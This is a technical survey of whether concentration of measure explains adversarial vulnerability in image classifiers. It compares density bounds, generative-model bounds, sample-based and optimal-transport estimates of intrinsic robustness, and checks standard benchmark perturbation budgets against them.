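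Since λ rises with image size, the volume shrinks faster than exponentially over this range. Most of the effect is common to all classes in a dataset. On ResynthDB at 32 by 32, the box around the whole dataset has a λ of 1.17, compared with 1.28 for an average class. The measurement therefore shows that these images fill little of the cube, but not that the classes are far apart, so it doesn't establish Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition.

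The box method makes real images look less localized than they are, for two reasons. A class need not fill its box, so its true volume may be much smaller than the box's. The box can also extend outside the cube. For uniform noise, 30,000 samples have a range of about 2.4 along a typical direction, which gives a λ of about −0.85 instead of 0.

The small sample causes the opposite error. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 coordinates, nearly as many as the 30,000 images, so some directions seem to have almost no variation only because there are too few samples. If the images were independent and roughly Gaussian, this would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 by 32 and 0.39 at 96 by 96. That is much less than the rise from 0.80 to 2.91, but 100 variants of the same photograph are far from independent, so the true effect could be larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the augmentation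 as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true class.

A box drawn around a sample may also miss new images from the class. With 30,000 independent images, a new one has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of falling outside the range along any given direction. At 96 by 96, the largest size, there are so many directions that a new image would fall outside along 1.8 of them on average, so the claim that the box holds the entire class is doubtful. The claim is more reasonable at 32 by 32, where the average is 0.2.

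*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) provides a check that does not use boxes. Its network estimates the probability density of ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical estimates. Encoding test images with the model takes 3.36 bits per coordinate, compared with 8 for uniform noise. This 4.64-bit difference implies that the natural logarithm of the density averages at least 3.2 per coordinate. U depends on the peak density, which is at least as high as the average, so λ is at least 3.2 for ImageNet as a whole.

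This is higher than any of the box estimates at 64 by 64, although the datasets differ. Guth and colleagues also found that probability varies greatly from image to image, so the peak could be much higher than the average. A few exceptional images can't explain the average, because 8-bit storage limits the rate for any image to ln 256, about 5.5.

### What the measured rates do to the bounds

For the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32, λ is 0.80 and n is 3,072. The L2 bound binds only if πε² + ln(2πε) exceeds 0.80 × 3,072, or about 2,458. This requires an ε of about 28, a typical change of half the pixel range per coordinate. Pizza, the least localized class in Food-30, has a λ of 0.66 and requires an ε of 25.

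A budget of 28 is so large that we can reach much the same conclusion without concentration. Any two images of this size are at most √3,072, or 55.4, apart in the L2 norm, so their average is within 27.7 of both. The classifier can give that average only one label, so two images with different labels can't both be safe, and at most one class can contain any safe images. The density bound improves on this argument only if λ is below π/4, or 0.785.

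For L0, the simple formula requires k to be about 2,748, or 89% of the coordinates, and the sharper formula reduces this to 64%. Combining the top half of one image with the bottom half of another again does better, because the result differs from each original in at most 50% of the coordinates.

The next table applies the bounds to the average VegSeed class at each size.

| Image size | L2 budget needed | Typical change per coordinate | Coordinates to change, simple L0 formula | Sharper L0 formula |
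|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 28 | 0.50 | 89% | 64% |
| 48 × 48 | 54 | 0.65 | more than all | 83% |
| 64 × 64 | 84 | 0.76 | more than all | 96% |
| 96 × 96 | 160 | 0.96 | more than all | more than all |

With the ImageNet estimate of 3.2, the L2 budget would have to exceed the cube's diagonal. The attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues typically succeeded with an MSE between 10^−6 and 10^−4, while the L2 bound requires 0.25 for 32 by 32 images. At an MSE of 10^−4 and the same image size, the bound is informative only if U is below about 12.

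Shafahi and colleagues anticipate that images might have no volume, and suggest adding uniform noise to each pixel before looking for adversarial examples. This makes U finite but can leave it very large. Noise of up to eight brightness steps in either direction spreads a single image over a box with sides of 16/255, for which λ is still 2.8.

### Data generated from a few latent variables

A class can occupy very little volume and still have strong concentration of measure. For example, a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.45 has a λ of 0.80, and the density bound needs an L2 budget of 28 at CIFAR-10 size. But if a classifier gets 1% of the class wrong, 99% of the class lies within 0.84 of an error, because shrinking the cube also shrinks the distances inside it. In the L0 norm, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* notes that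 the concentration function is the same for a cube of any size. A classifier can avoid these errors by labeling the whole cube correctly, if the other classes are elsewhere. The density bound is vacuous whether or not the classifier does this, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Generative models provide a way to calculate concentration for data of this kind. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to a generator with d Gaussian inputs, called latent variables, and a largest stretch factor of L. The images have no volume in the cube if d is less than n, but the Gaussian inequality still applies to the latent variables. If a classifier divides the generated images equally among K classes, the share with a label-changing perturbation of size η is at least

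K · (Φ(a + η/L) − Φ(a)), where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K).

The number of coordinates n does not appear in the bound. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm matches that of the latent vectors, about √d for d latent variables. For L = 1, the radius of 2L that reaches more than 80% of images is 20% of the average image norm when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. Repeating every pixel in a b × b block multiplies both L and the image norm by b, so the bound also grows by a factor of b, as the enlarged-MNIST theorem requires.

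The bound was tested on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a generator with 100 latent variables. The table gives the size of the perturbation that is enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images, as a share of the norm of the image or latent vector.

| Dataset and type of change | Upper limit from the bound | Measured on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
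| SVHN, latent variables | 0.016 | 0.0061 to 0.0066 |
| SVHN, image | 0.36 | 0.0039 to 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, latent variables | 0.016 | 0.0025 to 0.0036 |
| CIFAR-10, image | 0.10 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

The image limits are nontrivial. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with a norm of 30, typical for pixels between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3. But the limits are 26 to 500 times larger than the perturbations that fooled the networks. In the latent space the gap is at most a factor of about 6, so most of the gap in image space comes from using a worst-case stretch to convert latent distances to image distances. If the generator stretched longer steps by the same factor, the 2L radius for CIFAR-10 would be about 1.3 times the image norm.

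The generated images also have to resemble the real data. To allow for a mismatch, Fawzi and colleagues raise their limit on the average perturbation by the average distance that generated images must move to match the real distribution.

Another problem is that a single generator must cross from one class to another and may stretch distances sharply between them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated an L of 27 for an MNIST generator and reported that the bound of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous below an L2 budget of 3. This is true of the simplified formulas, but the general formula above still guarantees that about 18% of images are vulnerable at a budget of 3 if the ten classes are equally common.

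Zhang and colleagues instead use a separate generator for each class. This lowers L, to between 8 and 10 for the digits 0 to 4, for example, but a perturbation can no longer move from one class to another through the generator, so they start from the classifier's errors. For a class with error rate q, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/L) of images lies within ε of an error, apart from a small allowance for places where the generator stretches distances by a factor of more than L. This limits intrinsic robustness, the best robust accuracy that any classifier with at least a given error rate can achieve.

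They applied this limit to generated images from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and compared it with networks trained on the same kind of images. The limit assumes an error rate of at least 15% in every class.

| L2 budget | Limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

At a budget of 2, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.2% under attack, only about three percentage points above the assumed rate without one. Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling random steps, which can miss the direction of greatest stretch and so underestimate L. A larger L would raise the limit on robustness, and concentration would explain even less of the networks' failures.

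The gap could still mean that the limit is too high. To test this, Zhang and colleagues restricted the attacks to images that the generator can produce. The same networks were then much more robust, with accuracies closer to the limit. A classifier could match one of these networks on generated images and be correct everywhere else. Under the error-region definition, its accuracy under any attack would equal its accuracy under the restricted one, because all its errors would be on generated images. The best possible robust accuracy must therefore be at least as high as the networks' true accuracy under restricted attacks. The measured accuracy may overstate the true accuracy, since the search for restricted attacks is difficult and can miss some.

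## Estimating concentration from a sample of images

Researchers can also estimate concentration directly from a dataset, without a generative model. Estimates from 2019 and 2021 were very low for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, for example, a classifier that gets 5.2% of images wrong could in principle get only 6.3% wrong under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255.

### Searching for a set that expands slowly

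Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose an error rate α and a budget ε. They set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10 to reflect the best classifiers of the time.
2. Set some of the images aside for testing.
3. Using the other images, search a family of simple sets for one that contains at least a share α of the images and whose ε-expansion contains as few as possible.
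4. Count the test images in the set and in its expansion.

The share of test images in the expansion is an estimate of the minimum adversarial risk, the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at least α can have. Intrinsic robustness is 100% minus this risk.

Any set the search finds corresponds to a classifier that is wrong everywhere inside the set and right everywhere else. Under the error-region definition, an attack on this classifier succeeds exactly when the input is within ε of the set, so the classifier's error rate under attack is the probability of the set's ε-expansion. If the set expands slowly, a robust labelling exists, but that doesn't mean anyone could learn it, because constructing it requires the true label of every possible input. A learning algorithm has only labelled examples and may never find a classifier whose errors all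 fall in a slowly expanding set.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate also cannot fall below the true minimum, because that minimum is taken over all possible sets. If the search misses the best set, the data look more concentrated than they are. The method can therefore show that concentration is weak, but a high estimate may only mean that the search was poor.

### Boxes and balls

For the L-infinity norm, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for dense clusters of images, covered them with T boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error set. They reasoned that an error inside a dense cluster would soon spread to the whole cluster. For L2, they built the error set from T balls centred on images, at each step adding the ball whose expansion took in the fewest extra images.

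They proved that the estimate from the best sets of these kinds converges to the true concentration as T grows, if the number of images is at least T⁴. Another version of the theorem needs only about T² images but converges more slowly. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 they used 40 boxes, for which T⁴ is 2.56 million, but the dataset has only 60,000 images. The search overfitted with this many boxes. The expansion of the chosen set contained 13.7% of the images used for the search and 18.1% of the test images.

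The next table gives their L2 results as the share of test images in the expansion. The half-space column uses an earlier search method by Gilmer and colleagues. For comparison, the uniform noise column gives the smallest share that the cube theorem allows for a starting set of exactly α.

| Dataset and α | L2 budget | Uniform noise, at least | Half-space | Union of balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 1.58 | 95% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
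| MNIST, 1% | 3.16 | over 99.99% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, 1% | 4.74 | over 99.99% | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.25 | 15% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.49 | 34% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.98 | 79% | 6.5% | 6.6% |

Real images are much less concentrated than noise because they vary far more along some directions. If CIFAR-10 images were Gaussian along the direction of the half-space, the growth in the table would imply a standard deviation of 8 to 10, compared with 0.29 for uniform noise, and a step of 0.49 would be tiny relative to that spread. Differences in overall brightness probably account for much of the spread, as in the earlier example of correlated pixels.

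On MNIST, the estimated risk with the balls was roughly half that with the half-space, while on CIFAR-10 the two estimates were nearly equal. The best family of sets therefore depends on the data and can also depend on the norm.

### Half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces for the L-infinity norm because these sets expand least for Gaussian data. A half-space expands slowly in L-infinity if the images vary a lot along its weight vector and the sum of the absolute weights is small. The principal components give directions of large variation, but they usually spread their weight over many pixels. Their search raises the entries of each component to higher and higher powers, keeping the signs, which shifts weight to the largest entries and turns the direction towards a single pixel. For each candidate direction, the search places the cut so that a share α of the images lies on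 one side. It then keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion.

This gave much lower estimates than the boxes on every dataset:

| Dataset and α | L-infinity budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN, 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
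| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The half-space estimate for MNIST at 0.3 overturned an earlier suggestion that an adversarially trained network from 2018 was already close to the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues had set α to match the network's ordinary error rate of 1.2% and estimated a minimum error rate under attack of 8.3%, compared with the network's actual 10.7%. The half-space estimate was only 1.75%, from a starting set of nearly the same size, which shows that most of the 8.3% came from the earlier search method.

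Prescott and colleagues divide the error in such an estimate into three parts:

- **Modelling error:** the best set may not belong to the family.
- **Finite-sample error:** the sampled images may not represent the distribution.
- **Optimization error:** the search may miss the best set in the family.

A richer family reduces the modelling error but usually increases the other two errors, as happened with the boxes. Only the finite-sample error can make the estimate too low.

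In the earlier check on Gaussian noise, the search came within 0.05 percentage points of the exact minimum, so the finite-sample and optimization errors were small there. That check can't measure modelling error, because a half-space is the best possible set for that distribution. For photographs, another argument limits all three errors. An expansion can't be smaller than the original set, so the CIFAR-10 minimum at 8/255 must lie between 5.2%, the size of the starting set, and 6.3%, the estimate. Better sets could lower the estimate by at most 1.1 percentage points, apart from sampling error. With 30,000 test images, the standard error of the 6.3% is about 0.14 points.

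Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. Their measurements support this under the error-region definition, but the L-infinity result has little to do with images. Even in uniform noise, the region where one chosen coordinate is below 0.052 has 5.2% of the probability and expands to only 8.3% at a budget of 8/255. MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is different, since a similar region of uniform noise would grow from 1.25% to 31%. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so few digits lie just outside a region defined by an intermediate brightness threshold.

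### Restricting the search to plausible errors

The procedure ignores the images' labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that this makes the limit unrealistically high. Their example has two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with the true boundary halfway between them. For a small α, the set that expands least is a half-space at the far edge of one cluster, away from the other class. A classifier with its errors there would be very robust, but any sensible learning method gets those points right and makes its mistakes near the boundary.

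They therefore require the error set to contain enough ambiguous images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people call an image a cat, 10% call it a dog, and the dataset labels it "cat", the image's uncertainty is 0.2. Uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the dataset's label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records many people's judgements of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that the best robust classifiers got wrong had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, so the search considered only sets with an average of at least 0.17.

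The table shows their estimates of intrinsic robustness for α = 5%, using balls for L2 and cubes for L-infinity.

| Budget | Any error set | Uncertain error sets only |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| L2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| L2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| L2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The paper's best-known figure is for an error rate of 8% rather than 5%. At 8/255, the requirement lowers that estimate from about 90% to 82%, while the best classifier at the time, with a similar error rate, had a robust accuracy of 66%. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate, but a better search might find an equally uncertain set that expands less, which would raise the figure. The choice of search can matter as much as the requirement. At 8/255 and α = 5%, requiring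 uncertain images lowers the estimate by 1.4 points, and replacing the cubes with half-spaces raises the unrestricted estimate by about the same amount.

Ambiguous images also seem too rare to explain most failures. Zhang and Evans excluded the most uncertain 2% of images for one robust classifier from 2019. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that would result if it had failed on every excluded image. So the classifier fails on nearly all of these images under attack, but they make up only a small part of the 40% of images on which it fails.

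The method also depends on human judgements, which most datasets lack. Zhang and Evans tried finding labelling errors automatically instead, but more than 30% of the images flagged this way had an uncertainty of zero according to human judgements.

### Optimal-transport bounds

Another approach uses the labels from the start and doesn't assume that the classifier makes any ordinary errors. It relies on the midpoint argument from the previous section: if two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can make them identical, so no classifier withstands the attack on both. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into an exact formula for two equally common classes. In a sample with k images per class:

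1. Calculate the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other.
2. Link the pairs that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest number M of linked pairs that have no image in common.

The lowest possible error rate under attack on the sample is M/(2k). With k = 2,000 images per class and M = 100 such pairs, it is 2.5%. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair, so the rate can't be lower, and a theorem on matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves it. Finding this rate is an optimal-transport problem in which matching two images counts as 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise.

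Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In L2, adversarially trained networks had error rates above the minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. In L-infinity, the minimum error rate was zero at almost every budget below 0.5 and rose to 50% at 0.5.

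The jump at 0.5 shows how the transport bound differs from a concentration estimate. With that budget, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform mid-grey, and a classifier can't tell which class the grey image came from. This counts as a failure under the transport bound, which compares the new label with the original image's class. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that labels the grey image correctly has made no error, so the concentration estimate need not jump.

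The minimum can be zero on a sample but higher for the whole distribution, because the optimal classifier for 4,000 images can memorize them and assign each one's surroundings to its class. Adding more images tends to bring the nearest pairs from different classes closer together, so small samples understate the true minimum. Concentration estimates avoid this problem by measuring the chosen set on new images, which these transport calculations don't do.

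*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) found a minimum adversarial risk of zero on CIFAR-10 samples at L-infinity budgets as high as 40/255, but cautions that the minimum may be higher for the true distribution. The paper therefore also replaces each image with a Gaussian centred on it. This gives higher lower bounds, which rise as the Gaussians get wider, but the data don't determine how wide they should be.

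With more than two classes, matching pairs of images is no longer enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, give each image a probability of correct classification under attack. Whenever an attacker can turn several images from different classes into the same image, their probabilities must sum to at most 1. A linear program then finds the highest average probability that these constraints allow.

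Suppose there are three equally common images, one from each class. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the classifier can guess between the two candidates and be right half the time. If all three can become the same image, the best accuracy falls to a third. (The paper prints these accuracies as losses.)

The full calculation for ten classes is too slow, so Dai and colleagues limited the number of images in each conflict. The limit made little difference at small budgets. At an L2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, there were 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four, but including them didn't change the bound.

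The table compares their results with the best certified classifiers available at the time.

| Dataset | L2 budget | Lowest possible error rate on the training images | Certified error rate of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap. A certified error rate counts every image that the method can't prove safe, including some on which every attack would fail, and the zeros apply only to the training images. But the gap was also large under actual attacks. On a three-class CIFAR-10 task, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 60% at a budget where the minimum was close to zero.

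Other researchers have worked on speeding up the multi-class calculation. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) uses an approximate algorithm to calculate lower bounds for four classes of MNIST and CIFAR images. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) makes larger problems feasible by leaving out conflicts among many classes, and tests its algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

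### Images larger than 32 by 32 pixels

All of these estimates are for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted that earlier concentration estimates covered only low-resolution images. They used images of up to 96 by 96 pixels, but measured the volume of image classes rather than how quickly sets expand.

For L-infinity, the estimate would probably remain low at any image size, because the error set can always depend on a single pixel. If that pixel's brightness is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, a set containing 5% of the images expands to 6.4% at a perturbation size of 8/255, however many other pixels there are.

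*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) provides indirect evidence for L2. It used the participation ratio to measure how many directions account for most of the variation among photographs of an ImageNet class, and found about 20, similar to CIFAR-10. The variance along the most variable direction is at least the total variance divided by this ratio. With 150,528 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation along that direction is at least about 22. If the images are roughly Gaussian along it, a half-space containing 5% of the class expands to contain at most about 6.6% at an L2 budget of 3.

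The same rule gives a standard deviation of at least 3.1 for a CIFAR-10 class, well below the 8 to 10 implied by the half-space results for the whole dataset, so the rule may also understate the spread at ImageNet size. The calculation suggests that L2 concentration is weak in large photographs too, but confirming this would require a direct estimate, because the tail of the distribution could differ from a Gaussian's.

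## Checking the perturbation budgets used on image benchmarks

Researchers who test defences on CIFAR-10 usually allow an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 or an L2 perturbation of 0.5. If the inputs were uniform noise, at least 53.1% of them would lie within the L-infinity budget of any set that fills half the cube, and at least 89.5% within the L2 budget. For real photographs, both budgets are far too small for the density bound to guarantee any failures. Estimates from samples suggest that concentration forces only about one extra error per hundred images.

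### Where the budgets come from

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across the leaderboard's four tracks. Three tracks use L-infinity budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the fourth uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The leaderboard has no track for MNIST or for sparse attacks.

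Papers from 2026 still use these numbers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) also applies 8/255 to Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The budgets began as experimental choices and were not derived from a concentration theorem. Aleksander Madry and co-authors used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that established adversarial training. In 2019 the same group's Robustness software library supplied networks trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2 for ImageNet. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) calls 4/255 the most popular choice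 on ImageNet. Seven CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

L2 budgets vary more. In the sample-based estimates, the MNIST budget of 1.58 equals an L-infinity budget of 0.1 multiplied by √(n/π), and the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.49 equals 4/255 multiplied by √(n/π) with CIFAR-10's larger n. Work on certified robustness uses smaller L2 budgets. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42).

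Sparse attacks have no agreed budget. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel, while Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) allow 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 200 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each pixel has three colour coordinates, so an attack on 20 pixels can change up to 60 coordinates.

### Each budget against three tests

The next table applies three tests to each budget. The noise columns start from a set that fills half the cube. The density column gives the smallest budget at which the bound would guarantee any failures in a class as tightly clustered as real images. The last column starts from a small set of errors and shows how much it must grow under attack, based on the best set found.

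| Dataset and budget | 99% radius for noise | Noise inputs reached at the budget | Radius needed at real density | Error rate without attack → estimated minimum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 0.93 | 77.4% | none is enough | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.93 | 53.1% | none is enough | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.93 | 51.6% | none is enough | 5% → 5.7% (rough) |
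| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 0.93 | over 99.99% | at least 11 | 1% → 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.93 | 89.5% | about 28 | 5% → 5.8% |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 0.93 | almost 100% | more than the cube's diagonal | 5% → 6.6% (rough) |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 38 pixels | 89% | none is enough | 5% → 6.6% (rough) |
| ImageNet, 200 pixels | 261 pixels | 96% | none is enough | 5% → 5.3% (rough) |

The density column uses substitute values because the published measurements don't cover these datasets at these sizes. For CIFAR-10 it uses λ = 0.80, the rate that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured for seed photographs of the same size. For ImageNet it uses λ = 3.2, the estimate for 64 by 64 photographs, and assumes that the rate is no lower at full size. For MNIST it uses a lower bound based on the 67 of 784 pixels that are black in all 60,000 training digits. If black occupies one of 256 brightness levels,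 those pixels alone make the peak density at least 256^67, or about 10^161.

On noise, two of the L2 budgets exceed the 99% radius, and the CIFAR-10 budget is more than half of it. With the density correction, however, a budget of 0.5 would have to be 56 times larger before the bound guaranteed anything.

The L2 bound remains weak even for larger images. At a budget of 3, the ImageNet bound guarantees failures only for peak densities up to 4 × 10^13, and a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.9997 already exceeds that. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with an ImageNet perturbation of length 10, which raises the limit to 10^138, but a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.997 exceeds that too.

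The L-infinity bound is weak. With a budget of 4/255, it guarantees that a set filling half the space expands by only 1.6 percentage points, and a peak density of 2.1 is enough to remove the guarantee. Real image densities are so high that even a budget of 1 would not restore the guarantee.

For sparse attacks on noise, the result depends on the formula. The table uses the best possible count for large n. The simpler formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for 20 pixels and about 10% for 200. With real densities, neither formula guarantees anything, even if the attacker may change every pixel. Both must then understate what the attacker can do, because replacing the whole image can always change the label.

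The sample estimates are low in every norm. On CIFAR-10, as the previous section showed, the L2 estimate is far below the figure for uniform noise, but an L-infinity estimate that low would not be unusual for noise.

Four entries in the last column are rough calculations, not estimates from the datasets. The ImageNet figure for L-infinity assumes an error set defined by one pixel with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the L2 figure comes from the participation-ratio calculation in the previous section. The sparse figures assume that errors occur on the darkest 5% of images and that average brightness is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Changing 20 of 1,024 pixels can lower the average by at most 0.02, which is small compared with that standard deviation.

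### A class that fills a thousandth of the cube

The L-infinity bound is stronger for a label that covers little of the cube. The earlier example with 1,000 labels used 8/255, which is twice the usual ImageNet budget. For a label that covers a share f, the guaranteed share of failures is

1 − U · (1 − Φ(α + √(2π) · ε)), where α = Φ⁻¹(1 − f).

Suppose f is 0.001 and the class fills its region evenly, so U is 1,000.

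1. The starting value α is 3.09, because a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3.09 with a probability of 0.001.
2. A budget of 4/255 adds 0.039, which gives 3.13.
3. The probability of exceeding 3.13 is 0.000875, so the safe part of the cube shrinks from 0.1% to at most 0.0875%.
4. Multiplying by 1,000 leaves at most 87.5% of the class safe.

The theorem therefore guarantees failures for about 12% of the class. The figure would be 3% if the class filled half the cube and 18% if it filled a millionth. Smaller classes are more vulnerable because a larger share of their volume lies near the edge, but the effect grows slowly as the class shrinks.

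Shafahi and colleagues write that the bound is informative only if ε is roughly f or smaller. This condition is backwards, since a larger budget only strengthens the guarantee. At ε = 0.001, the guarantee covers less than 1% of the class.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the class fills its region evenly. The guarantee disappears if the densest part of the class is just 14% denser than the average (a peak density of 1,142 instead of 1,000). Real photographs are far more clustered than that. A classifier with 1,000 labels can assign each class a thousandth of the cube, but almost all of that region is empty space around the images.

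That empty space could make the classifier robust. A classifier could instead refuse to label unfamiliar inputs and give a CIFAR-10-sized class only the exact region it occupies. If the class fills this region evenly and has λ = 0.80, the same formula guarantees that at least 99.6% of its images lie within 8/255 of an input that the classifier refuses to label. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with a "don't know" label falls outside the theorem's premise about dividing up the cube, but that an attacker can still degrade its performance by pushing images into the "don't know" region. A refusal may do less harm than a wrong label in some applications, but it still counts as a failure on a benchmark.

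### The best robust accuracy so far

This table combines Bunzel's counts and averages with the best entries on RobustBench and in its model collection. The two CIFAR-10 limits come from the sample estimates and assume an ordinary error rate of about 5%. The ImageNet limit is a rough calculation using the single-pixel error set, adjusted to the best network's error rate.

| Track | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Same network without attack | Estimated limit |
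|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 73.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 85.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 42.7% | 75.2% | no estimate |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 59.7% | 78.6% | about 77% |

On CIFAR-10, the best L-infinity network falls 20 percentage points short of the L-infinity limit, and the best L2 network falls 9 points short of the L2 limit. The L-infinity network gets 6.3% of images wrong without an attack, slightly more than the limit assumes. Adjusting for this would lower the limit to roughly 92.5%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Requiring errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous lowers the published limits to 91.0% in L-infinity and 91.7% in L2, leaving gaps of 17 and 7 points.

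Training can achieve higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than the leaderboard shows. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a much larger network on web-scale data and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to about 71%, 11 points above the best leaderboard entry at the same budget and image size. Earlier networks were evidently not close to a geometric limit.

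Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests the same. The 2018 network of Madry and co-authors has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on the leaderboard, compared with 73.7% for the best network from 2024. The budget, the images and the number of coordinates did not change between the two. The improvement came from larger networks, better training and, in the best recent entries, tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Smaller networks trained with little compute remain well behind. The fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reaches 50.5% with an 18-layer network.

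Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. For the most robust model, Bunzel uses its AutoAttack score of 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1%, and the model now ranks second. Another model fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. The gaps between measured accuracy and the estimated limits may therefore be larger than they appear.

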